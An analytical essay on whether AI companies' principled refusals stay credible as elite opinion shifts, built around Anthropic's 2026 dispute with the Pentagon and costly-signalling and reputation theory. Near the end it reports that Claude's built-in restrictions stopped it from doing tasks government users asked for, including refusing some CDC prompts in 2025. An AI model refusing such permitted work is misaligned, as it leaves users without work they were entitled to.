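# Whether AI Companies' Principled Stands Stay Credible When Elite Opinion Shifts

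## What a principled stand is and who judges it

AI companies sometimes reject a customer's terms and cite a principle as the reason. On February 26, 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Employees of its top rivals, OpenAI and Google, signed an open letter supporting the refusal, and OpenAI's chief executive defended Anthropic on television (O'Brien and Toropin, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, 2026). On February 27, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On September 27, he hosted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for dinner at the White House. In *Scoop*, Curi and Caputo (2026) interpreted the invitation as a sign of improving relations, although an appeals court had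 ruled against Anthropic two days earlier.

The applause in February and the dinner in September are poor guides to how far an observer should believe the company's next promise, because both depended heavily on what other people wanted at the time.

### The companies and the Pentagon

Amodei and other former leaders of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explained that this legal form obliges the company to weigh its shareholders' interests against a public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI. OpenAI, under its chief executive Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Google makes the Gemini models and has the longest history of military refusals. In 2018, protests by many of its employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, led Google to decline to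 renew the contract and pledge not to use AI in weaponry. It withdrew that pledge in 2025. By February 2026 all three companies, and Elon Musk's xAI, had contracts to supply AI to the military.

Pete Hegseth heads the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had used a version of Claude built for national security since March 2025, and that July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It then asked for an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use an AI model for every purpose the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which became known as its red lines. The Pentagon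 responded with a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. The designation bars the supplier's products from military systems and from some contractors' work.

### Stands, credibility and elite opinion

A company takes a principled stand when it makes a public refusal or pledge, justifies it by a principle, and gives up money, access or favour as a result. If a company declines a contract quietly, outsiders can't hold it to that refusal later. If it declines because the margin is thin, it is making an ordinary business decision. A promise not to build something nobody wants to buy is little evidence of principle, because the company gives up nothing by making it.

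Cost is the hardest part of the definition to apply, because nobody knows it when the company takes its stand. O'Brien and Toropin judged that Anthropic could afford to lose a defence contract. The designation was a bigger threat. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case: Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A refusal can also win customers, which may make the final cost much smaller than it first appeared.

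Whether a company has broken a stand also depends on how the stand was worded. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different grounds for the two red lines. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He objected less strongly to fully autonomous weapons, saying that they might one day prove critical to national defence but that today's AI systems are not reliable enough to run them. Anthropic would therefore not be breaking its word if it lifted the weapons restriction after a real gain in reliability, but lifting the surveillance restriction would be much harder to reconcile with what Amodei wrote.

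Credibility is the probability informed observers assign to a company keeping its stand when doing so harms its interests. Because it is a belief, two well-informed people can look at the same record and put it at 30% and 80%. The condition about harm matters because a pledge that a company has kept through five easy years has hardly been tested. Credibility also applies to a particular stand, so a company may deserve belief on surveillance and much less on how carefully it will release its next model.

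This differs from the trust that the Pentagon said it had lost, which is a customer's trust in a supplier. In the California case, the government argued that it could not trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models, and Judge Rita Lin found that this distrust was the only ground left that applied to Anthropic in particular. A refusal that persuades outsiders that Anthropic will hold its red lines can also weaken a military buyer's trust, because it shows the buyer that there are some things Anthropic will not sell.

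A company can keep its stand and the forbidden use may still happen. The court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the Pentagon and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The company controls only which terms it signs and whether it keeps supplying new models. In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy described a similar limit in OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI had negotiated some structural safeguards, but the only way she could find to force the government to comply was OpenAI's freedom to walk away.

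Elite opinion means the publicly expressed judgements of officials, legislators, executives, investors, journalists and prominent researchers, which can be quite different from their private views. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives in a meeting on February 24 that their concerns were "understandable". Three days later he publicly accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal".

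### Popular, right, or likely to last

People who argue about a stand often run together whether it is popular, whether it is right and whether the company will keep it.

Popularity is a fact about the audience. It can change in a day while the company does nothing at all.

Whether a stand is right depends on the arguments, and both sides of this dispute had serious ones. Amodei pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. Before Amodei's statement appeared, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had written on social media that the military had no interest in mass surveillance, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. He also wrote that no company should dictate how the military makes operational decisions.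 Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued against Anthropic on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Duffy thought the designation legally dubious but still held that Congress, not a company's terms of service, should set the legal limits on AI in war. It is therefore possible to think both that the Pentagon behaved badly and that Anthropic was the wrong party to set the limits.

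Whether the company will keep its stand is a question about its future behaviour. Someone who thinks Anthropic's red lines are mistaken can still be confident that it will hold them, and Thayer's complaint is strongest if it does. Conversely, Google made its weapons pledge in response to a popular protest but dropped it seven years later. Popularity does matter indirectly, because the people who approve or disapprove can make a stand easier or harder to keep.

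### What each audience can give or take away

Officials have the most varied powers. They award contracts and security clearances. A Pentagon agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, but officials can take business away much faster than that. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration to other suppliers. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of the classified AI work had already moved.

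Courts can slowly undo some of this. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, but a month later the appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different statute. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear that case. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to do so. Even a complete victory would not make the Pentagon a customer again, since Lin accepted that it may choose its own AI supplier.

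Legislators could write a company's limit into law, so that the company would no longer have to defend it alone. They could also hold hearings or do nothing. Senator Mark Warner, who leads the Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called himself "deeply disturbed" that the Pentagon was reportedly bullying a leading US company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Four senators from both parties wrote a letter asking the two sides to keep negotiating. Duffy called the letter thoughtful but considered it far too little from a body that can legislate.

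The consequences of a refusal depend largely on what rivals do. If every supplier refuses, the customer has to bargain, but if one accepts, the company that refused loses the work. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. Altman said on February 27 that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, and within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. A competitor that praises a refusal gives up nothing unless it also turns down the contract. OpenAI responded that by signing, it had secured every safety term Anthropic wanted, and more.

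Some of an AI company's customers depend on the government for revenue. Duffy found that several defence contractors had begun moving to other AI suppliers within days of Hegseth's announcement, before the Pentagon had said which law it was using.

Staff are hard to replace in this industry, and they can protest or leave. Employees drove Google's retreat from Project Maven. O'Brien and Toropin suggested that if Amodei had given way, he might have lost the trust of talented people who joined Anthropic for its promises about safety. Employees can also help a competitor. A group from OpenAI and Google, writing in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

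Investors supply capital, and once a company lists its shares, they also judge it daily through the share price. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Axios suggested that its public benefit status might lead some investors to discount the stock. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* raised the possibility that analysts would call the company slow and too safe whenever OpenAI released something stronger. Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that the shares sold at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78. This is good evidence of demand for the shares, but we can't infer from it whether the February refusal raised or lowered the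 price.

Safety advocates, meaning the researchers and nonprofit groups who work on the risks of AI, read policies and contracts closely, and others rely on their informed opinions. They have little money to give or withhold, but if they stopped vouching for a company, its credibility would probably suffer well before its sales did. Civil liberties groups play a similar role on surveillance, and the American Civil Liberties Union was among those that filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

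### Government demands and commercial demands

Governments ask AI companies for use without limits, for access that the companies cannot interrupt, and for obedience to orders. The any-lawful-use clause is a demand for use without limits. Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a June 2026 presidential memo barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on without prior government approval. That same month, the administration directed Anthropic to keep its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from foreign nationals, and the company took both offline, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Refusing a contract term in February is consistent with complying with a directive in June, because a supplier may decline terms it dislikes but has far less freedom to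 decline an export control.

Commercial pressure pushes AI companies to sell advertising, enter new markets and release models faster. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of advertising. Amodei says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In April, Anthropic held its Mythos model back from the general public and offered it to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

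A government demand usually comes from a named official, sometimes with a deadline, and the official can do much more than stop buying from the company. Commercial pressure mostly doesn't come from any one person. No one gives an AI company an ultimatum to run advertisements, but its managers see the money go to a competitor every quarter, and they may give in by small steps that outsiders can't date. A company's record of resisting one kind of pressure is therefore only weak evidence of how it will respond to the other.

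### Main events of 2026

- January 9: Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put an any-lawful-use clause in every contract for AI services.
- February 26: Amodei publicly refused to drop Anthropic's two red lines.
- February 27: Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal.
- April 7: Anthropic announced the restricted release of Mythos.
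- June: Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline under an export directive; the administration had lifted the restrictions by June 30, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.
- August 27: Judge Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic.
- September 25: The appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one; Trump and Amodei dined on September 27.
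- November 18: Anthropic priced its first public share sale, which raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

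## How a costly refusal shows what a company values

Outsiders can judge how much a company cares about a principle only by what it does, and they know it has every reason to exaggerate its principles when customers and recruits like them. A costly signal is an action that reveals a company's values because a company without those values would find it too expensive.

### Spence's job market

The idea comes from labour economics. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who can't tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. Some are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, but it costs the weaker applicants twice as much in money and effort combined. For y units of education, their cost is y and the stronger applicants' cost is y/2.

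Suppose the employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least t units of education and 1 to everyone else. A weak applicant who studies nets 2 − t, so studying isn't worthwhile if t is above 1. A strong applicant who studies nets 2 − t/2, which beats a wage of 1 as long as t is below 2. If t is between 1 and 2, only the strong applicants study, and the employer's belief that educated people are more productive is correct. At t = 1.5, for example, a strong applicant would net 1.25 by studying and a weak one 0.5.

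A signal can separate the two groups only if it costs less for those who have the hidden quality. If education cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma. Spence even found stable outcomes in which everyone pays for an education that conveys no information, because employers expect it.

For an AI company, the hidden quality is how much it values the principle. Two companies may lose the same contract by refusing, but the more committed one would also lose something by signing, perhaps the staff who joined because of the principle or its founders' sense of why the company exists. It therefore gives up less on balance by refusing. Spence counted psychic costs as well as money, so his model can include these losses.

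He also noted that if education is too productive relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal. Public approval can weaken a refusal as a signal in the same way, because a company that expects to gain customers and grateful staff may refuse for that reason alone. A signal can also fail if it is available only in certain amounts. If applicants could buy only one unit of education or three, one would be too little to set the strong applicants apart and three would be more than the higher wage was worth to them. Similarly, a company doesn't choose how much others demand of it. One that has only had small contracts to turn down has had no chance to show greater commitment, and one that gives in to a threat to its existence may still have been more committed than most.

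*Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of how rating agencies judge companies' environmental and social conduct, applies Spence's condition to corporate promises. A firm that rebuilds an industrial process or closes a coal boiler spends money it can't recover, and outsiders can check that it did. Publishing a net-zero pledge costs very little, whether the firm is clean or dirty. Most AI safety pledges also cost very little to make. They become informative, if they ever do, when the company has to give something up to keep them.

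### Sinking costs and tying hands

Political scientists used the same reasoning to explain how governments convince one another that they mean what they say. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two methods. Leaders sink costs when they take a loss now, whatever happens later, for example by mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they ensure that backing down later would hurt them, usually because the public at home would punish them for it. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

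Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credited Fearon with clarifying the difference between signalling and commitment, which scholars had often confused. A sunk cost is evidence of what the sender already wants, whereas tied hands change what the sender will want to do later, even if its values are weak. The economist Thomas Schelling recommended tied hands to American policymakers in the 1950s, as Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*.

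In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) found two more methods by asking when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what happens later. The sender bears installment costs in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. It bears reducible costs immediately but can offset them by keeping its word. Quek pointed out that most real signals mix several of these methods.

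Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is a mixture too. The company can't recover the income it has already lost, but it could still try to avoid losing next year's by giving in, so the refusal works like a series of instalments it can stop paying. Amodei also tied Anthropic's hands to some extent by publishing his reasons, because a reversal would embarrass the company in front of everyone who had read them.

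*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies all four mechanisms to AI. It focuses mainly on how policymakers can reveal their own intentions and assess those of others. In the report's examples, public commitments to test AI models tie hands, large investments in testing facilities sink costs, and sustained verification of AI systems is an installment cost. The report classes investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost, because its price can be offset over time.

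One of their three case studies, on companies that release large language models, cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similarly capable. The researchers treated the revenue Anthropic might lose as an installment cost and concluded that the delay had made its safety commitments more credible. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so the praise for a competitor was awkward for OpenAI.

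The delay was probably weaker evidence than they suggested. Nobody outside Anthropic could measure the revenue it lost by waiting, and a company whose product wasn't ready would also have waited. The case is still useful because it shows that the strength of such evidence depends heavily on what an opportunist would have done in the same position.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, states that dependence exactly. The figures below are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured such rates for AI companies.

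Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be committed to its principle or to be an opportunist, as if it were picked at random from 100 companies of each kind. Committed companies refuse an objectionable demand 90% of the time, whatever reaction they expect. Opportunists refuse 20% of the time when they expect hostility and 70% when they expect praise.

When companies expect hostility, 90 committed companies and 20 opportunists refuse, so an observer who sees a refusal should be about 82% confident (90 of 110) that the company is committed. When companies expect applause, 90 committed companies and 70 opportunists refuse, so the observer's confidence should rise only to about 56% (90 of 160).

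Suppose opinion then turns against the companies that were applauded for refusing. If 90% of the 90 committed companies and 30% of the 70 opportunists stand by their refusal, 81 committed companies and 21 opportunists remain. An observer who sees a company stand by its refusal should now be about 79% confident that it is committed.

| What the observer sees | Committed companies that do this | Opportunists that do this | Belief before | Belief after |
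|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal when the company expects hostility | 90% | 20% | 50% | 82% |
| Refusal when the company expects applause | 90% | 70% | 50% | 56% |
| The applauded company holds on after opinion turns | 90% | 30% | 56% | 79% |
| The applauded company gives way after opinion turns | 10% | 70% | 56% | 16% |

A company whose first refusal was popular can therefore become almost as credible as one that faced hostility from the start, but only if it holds its position when opinion turns against it. If it gives in, the observer's belief that it is principled falls well below the initial 50%.

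The calculation depends on the reaction the company expected when it decided, which may differ from the reaction it got. In February 2026, Anthropic faced both a hostile Pentagon and a sympathetic technology industry. Two people who agree on every fact of the dispute can therefore reach very different conclusions. One who thinks Amodei was mainly worried about the government will use the 20% figure for opportunists, while one who thinks he was counting on the approval of engineers and customers will use something closer to 70%.

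The starting belief matters as much. A sceptic who begins at 10% and sees a company refuse despite hostility should move only to about 33%. The assumption that committed companies refuse just as often under threat is also generous. If fear of the government cut their refusal rate to 60%, an observer who began at even odds would reach 75% instead of 82%.

The company's credibility is the chance that it will keep its stand. This is higher than the chance that it is committed, because an opportunist may keep a stand too. When opinion turns in the example, the observer is 56% sure that the company is committed, but the chance that it will keep its stand is about 64%.

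Tied hands widen this gap. Suppose the company has made reversing so embarrassing that 80% of opportunists would keep the stand. The chance that the company keeps it rises from 64% to about 86%. But if it does, the observer's belief that it is committed rises only from 56% to 59%, because most opportunists would have kept the stand too. A buyer or a citizen who only needs the stand to last should welcome tied hands. Someone trying to predict how the company will behave when it is free to choose learns much more from a stand it could easily have dropped.

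### What volatility does to the price of commitment

Opinion turned only once in the example, but in practice it can turn repeatedly, and government policy can turn with it. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described Washington's approach to AI regulation as more proactive but volatile. On June 2, an executive order called on AI companies to submit their models voluntarily for safety testing before release. Three days later, a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A company known for its restrictions might have hoped to gain from the order but had reason to fear the directive.

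Another invented example shows how such swings affect what a company gives up by making a promise. A stand earns a company 10 in a good period and loses it 10 in a bad one. Good and bad periods are equally likely, and the company can tell at the start of each period which kind it is in. A flexible company takes the stand only in good periods, so it earns 10 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 5 a period. A company that has bound itself to the stand must take it in every period, so it averages 0, which is 5 less than the flexible company.

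If the swings double to 20, the flexible company averages 10 and the bound company still averages 0, so a company that binds itself gives up an average of 10, twice as much as before. The stand's average value hasn't changed, but the freedom to drop it is worth more, much as a financial option is worth more when the underlying price is more volatile.

The cost of binding in this example is the loss in a bad period multiplied by the chance of a bad period. Bigger rewards in good periods don't change this cost, because both companies collect them. A board deciding whether to bind the company should therefore ask how large the loss in a bad period could be and how often bad periods will come.

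Volatility increases what a company must give up to keep a commitment, so keeping it reveals more about what the company values. Suppose one company values keeping its word at 7 a period, apart from any money it makes by doing so, and another values it at 12. In a calm market, where commitment means giving up 5, both will commit, and observers learn only that each company's value is above 5. If volatility raises that sacrifice to 10, the first company drops out, and observers who see the second stay committed learn that its value is above 10.

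However, the company that dropped out did care about keeping its word, just not enough to do so once that meant giving up more, so it wasn't an opportunist. Keeping a stand is stronger evidence of commitment in a volatile period than in a stable one, but a company that abandons its stand in a volatile period is also more likely to have been committed to it at first.

A company may also bind itself for purely commercial reasons. If customers would pay more than 5 a period for the assurance that a company won't change its terms, even a company with no principles would accept the smaller price. Observers should subtract that gain before they treat a binding arrangement as a sacrifice.

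### Why reputations fade

A refusal can become weaker evidence of a company's values over time. How much weaker depends partly on how well outsiders can see the company's later conduct and partly on whether the company may have changed.

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) models a long-lived player who meets a succession of others, each of whom plays only once. She may be a committed type, who always acts in the same way, or a normal type, who does whatever earns her the most over time. In the introductory example, if the others trust her, she earns 2 for behaving well and 3 for behaving badly. If they don't trust her, she earns 0 for behaving well and 1 for behaving badly. The others never see what she does, only a public sign that is more likely to be favourable when she has behaved well.

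A patient normal player does well at first, possibly for a long time, by imitating the committed type. Cripps and colleagues proved that she can't keep this up forever and that the others will almost surely learn that she is not the committed type. Once her reputation is secure, a single bad sign hardly changes anyone's mind, because bad signs sometimes follow good behaviour too. A small lapse then does her reputation almost no harm, so she is tempted to lapse again. Over a long enough run, these lapses produce a pattern of signs that a committed player would not have produced.

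The proof rests on a few main conditions:

- Monitoring is noisy, so that any sign can follow any action.
- With enough observations, the others could still work out from the frequency of the signs how she has been behaving.
- The committed conduct is against the normal player's immediate interest, given how the others respond to it.
- Her type is fixed at the start and never changes.

If the others could observe her perfectly and the committed type always took the same action, one lapse would show that she wasn't that type, and the fear of being exposed could keep her imitating it indefinitely.

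The first condition separates two kinds of promise that AI companies make. Signing a contract with an any-lawful-use clause is a single, definite act that journalists and competitors would probably find out about. Testing a new model a little less thoroughly than last time is hard to see from outside, and a bad result might be bad luck. We should therefore expect an opportunist to lose its reputation for careful testing gradually, through many small lapses, but to keep its reputation for refusing a contract term until it signs.

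In this model, when a player really is committed, observers' belief in that commitment never falls on average, so the theorem does not show that observers forget companies that really are committed. To explain why a deserved reputation also fades, a model must include something that keeps renewing observers' doubt. Cripps and colleagues suggested models in which the player's type can change over time.

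A company's values can change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might assure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle is what Patell and Guest call type shift, in which different people take over the decisions or the same people come to want different things, so a signal that was once sincere no longer describes the sender. A new chief executive or new shareholders could cause the same shift at an AI company.

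A rough calculation shows how quickly doubt can return. Observers were 79% confident that the company was committed to its principles. If a committed company has a 10% chance each year of becoming an opportunist, and opportunists never become committed, that confidence should fall to about 71% after one year and 47% after five without new evidence. It falls even though the company has done nothing wrong, because no test has shown whether the company is still committed. How long customers remember a refusal has to be measured separately.

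Patell and Guest describe a second obstacle, power shift, in which the stakes outgrow the sacrifice the sender once made. The revenue Anthropic risked by delaying its first chatbot is a poor guide to what it would give up now that it is a listed company. After such a change, a promise can reassure people only if the company would lose more by breaking it than it could gain at its new size.

### Where the model falls short

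Spence's employer eventually learns how productive each worker is and can correct mistaken beliefs about education. People who watch AI companies rarely get such a clear answer, because they never see the motive. Anthropic called its promise to keep advertisements out of Claude a "principled decision", and published this statement alongside a Super Bowl campaign that mocked the advertisements in ChatGPT (Fortune, 2026). Altman called the campaign dishonest, according to TechRadar's *‘I wonder why Anthropic would go for something so clearly dishonest’*. A company that sincerely disliked advertising might well boast about it, but so might one that only wanted to embarrass a competitor, so the boast doesn't help observers tell them apart.

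Observers also misjudge costs. They can read the value of a lost contract in the newspapers, but they can't see which private customers quietly left or which ones came because of the refusal. Imbrie and colleagues warned that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A loss that an official considers crippling may look tolerable to a company with a rich investor.

Even when people know the cost, they don't always draw the conclusion the theory predicts. In his 2020 experiments, Quek found that most kinds of signal did not increase credibility when the cost was low but increased it a great deal when the cost was high. Only reducible costs helped at both levels. His earlier *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016) found that people he randomly assigned to be resolved sank costs more often, but recipients didn't interpret the signal as they should have. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer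 and Renshon got a more encouraging result in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*. Members of Israel's parliament considered both sunk costs and tied hands when they judged a leader's resolve.

Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, found that recipients trusted a promise more often when it had taken more effort to make, although the people who made such promises were not significantly more trustworthy. When Bradley asked them directly, the recipients didn't believe that promises that took more effort were more reliable. None of these experiments involved a company and its audience, so they don't measure how strongly a real refusal moves opinion. They do suggest that a visible sacrifice can win trust for reasons that have little to do with Spence's logic.

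A company that makes no sacrifice may still have principles. Feltovich and colleagues (2002) showed that people of high quality sometimes do better by not signalling, if others have enough independent information about them. Others can then take their silence as a sign of confidence. An AI company with a long record of quiet caution might reasonably skip a dramatic public refusal.

The example also assumed that everyone can recognise a kept promise. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and committed the company to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that Anthropic later treated Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model although its current policy didn't publicly define ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how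 the standards worked. One observer will see a broken promise and another a legitimate update, so their estimates of the company's credibility will then move in opposite directions.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on their pledges to the US government. Only five received credit for reporting safety evaluations. The paper recommended that future commitments be clearly defined, fit each company's role, and include a way to verify them publicly.

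A harder problem is that companies may be committed to different principles. A company might sign an any-lawful-use contract because it believes that elected officials, not suppliers, should set the limits on military AI. The example leaves out this possibility, because it treats every company that accepts the demand as either an opportunist or a committed company that lapsed. If OpenAI sincerely holds that belief, its agreement with the Pentagon is not evidence of weakness. The way to test its sincerity would be to see whether it still defers to the government when it loses customers or staff by doing so.

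### Stubborn or mistaken companies

The same arithmetic doesn't show whether a company is principled or obstinate. Suppose that 70 of the 100 committed companies hold a considered principle and the other 30 have leaders who are stubborn about everything. If both groups refuse 90% of the time, the expected ratio among companies that have refused every time is still 70 to 30, whether after one test or ten. An observer can therefore become more certain that a company will keep refusing and still learn nothing about why.

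Stubbornness is nearly as good a reason as principle to expect Anthropic's red lines to survive another year. But the difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to admire the company, or whether to trust it with a decision in which it ought to change its mind.

Observers need to see how the company responds to reasons as well as to pressure. A principled company should hold its position when only the consequences of holding it change, and reconsider when the facts behind it change. Amodei's stated objection to autonomous weapons can be tested this way because it depends on whether AI systems are reliable enough. If good evidence showed that they were and Anthropic still refused without giving a new reason, it would be fair to call the company stubborn. If it dropped the restriction after a fall in its share price, with reliability unchanged, the stated principle was probably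 never the real reason.

A company can also refuse because it has misjudged the consequences. If its managers expect to lose one contract and instead provoke a campaign against the whole business, the refusal shows only that they were willing to lose the contract. Their actions after they learn the full consequences are much better evidence of what they value.

The principle may also be wrong. People have made enormous sacrifices for bad ideas, so the size of a sacrifice doesn't show that the idea behind it is good.

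## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and the government's response

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26, 2026, two days after Hegseth listed the penalties to Amodei in person. Because Anthropic knew roughly what it was risking, the refusal is unusually good evidence of what it was prepared to lose. Its actual losses are harder to establish and depend partly on two court cases that may run for years.

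### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Both prohibitions were already in force in July 2025, when the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million to spread AI through the department.

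The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated with Amodei by email, and the two exchanged draft contract language from early December until March 4. On January 9, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services, which meant that exempting Anthropic would now require an exception to department policy.

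The argument was also becoming public. In an essay published in January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

They met on February 24. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, told the court that Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might take Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The government did not dispute Heck's account.

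Amodei answered on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to make the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have stopped military suppliers from buying Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

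Some agencies cut off access within hours. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

The formal grounds came afterwards, in a four-page memo that Michael wrote on Monday, March 2. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received the notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and told him, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, on March 5 according to Judge Lin and March 6 according to the appeals court. No deal followed, and Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

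### What the disputed words meant

Under the Pentagon's phrase, a company's restriction seems either to add nothing, because the use is already illegal, or to overrule what Congress and the courts have allowed. Officials who said they had no wish to conduct mass surveillance could therefore still object to a contract that forbade it, because they objected to the company setting the limit.

Anthropic thought the word "lawful" offered much less protection than it seemed to. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". His objection on weapons was about reliability. A lawful attack can still go badly wrong if the system carrying it out misidentifies the target.

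Neither side's wording settles the borderline cases, so someone has to decide when a large search of Americans' data becomes mass surveillance, or how much human supervision keeps a weapon from being autonomous. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the red lines. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic had asked for such a role. Michael's worry was still reasonable, because a commander can't plan around a call whose outcome is unknown the way they can around a fixed prohibition.

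### The government's case

The government's main argument is about authority. Voters choose the President, who appoints the Secretary of War with the Senate's consent, but nobody elected Amodei. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this argument in the appeals court's majority opinion, writing that "in our Republic, it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). If each supplier set its own limits, a general using five companies' models could face five different sets of rules in one operation, none written by anyone he answers to.

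Officials had practical complaints too. The appeals court noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users asked for. Government lawyers in California repeatedly raised one example from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that nothing suggested malice. The government can fairly reply that a refusal during combat could get people killed even if no one intended it.

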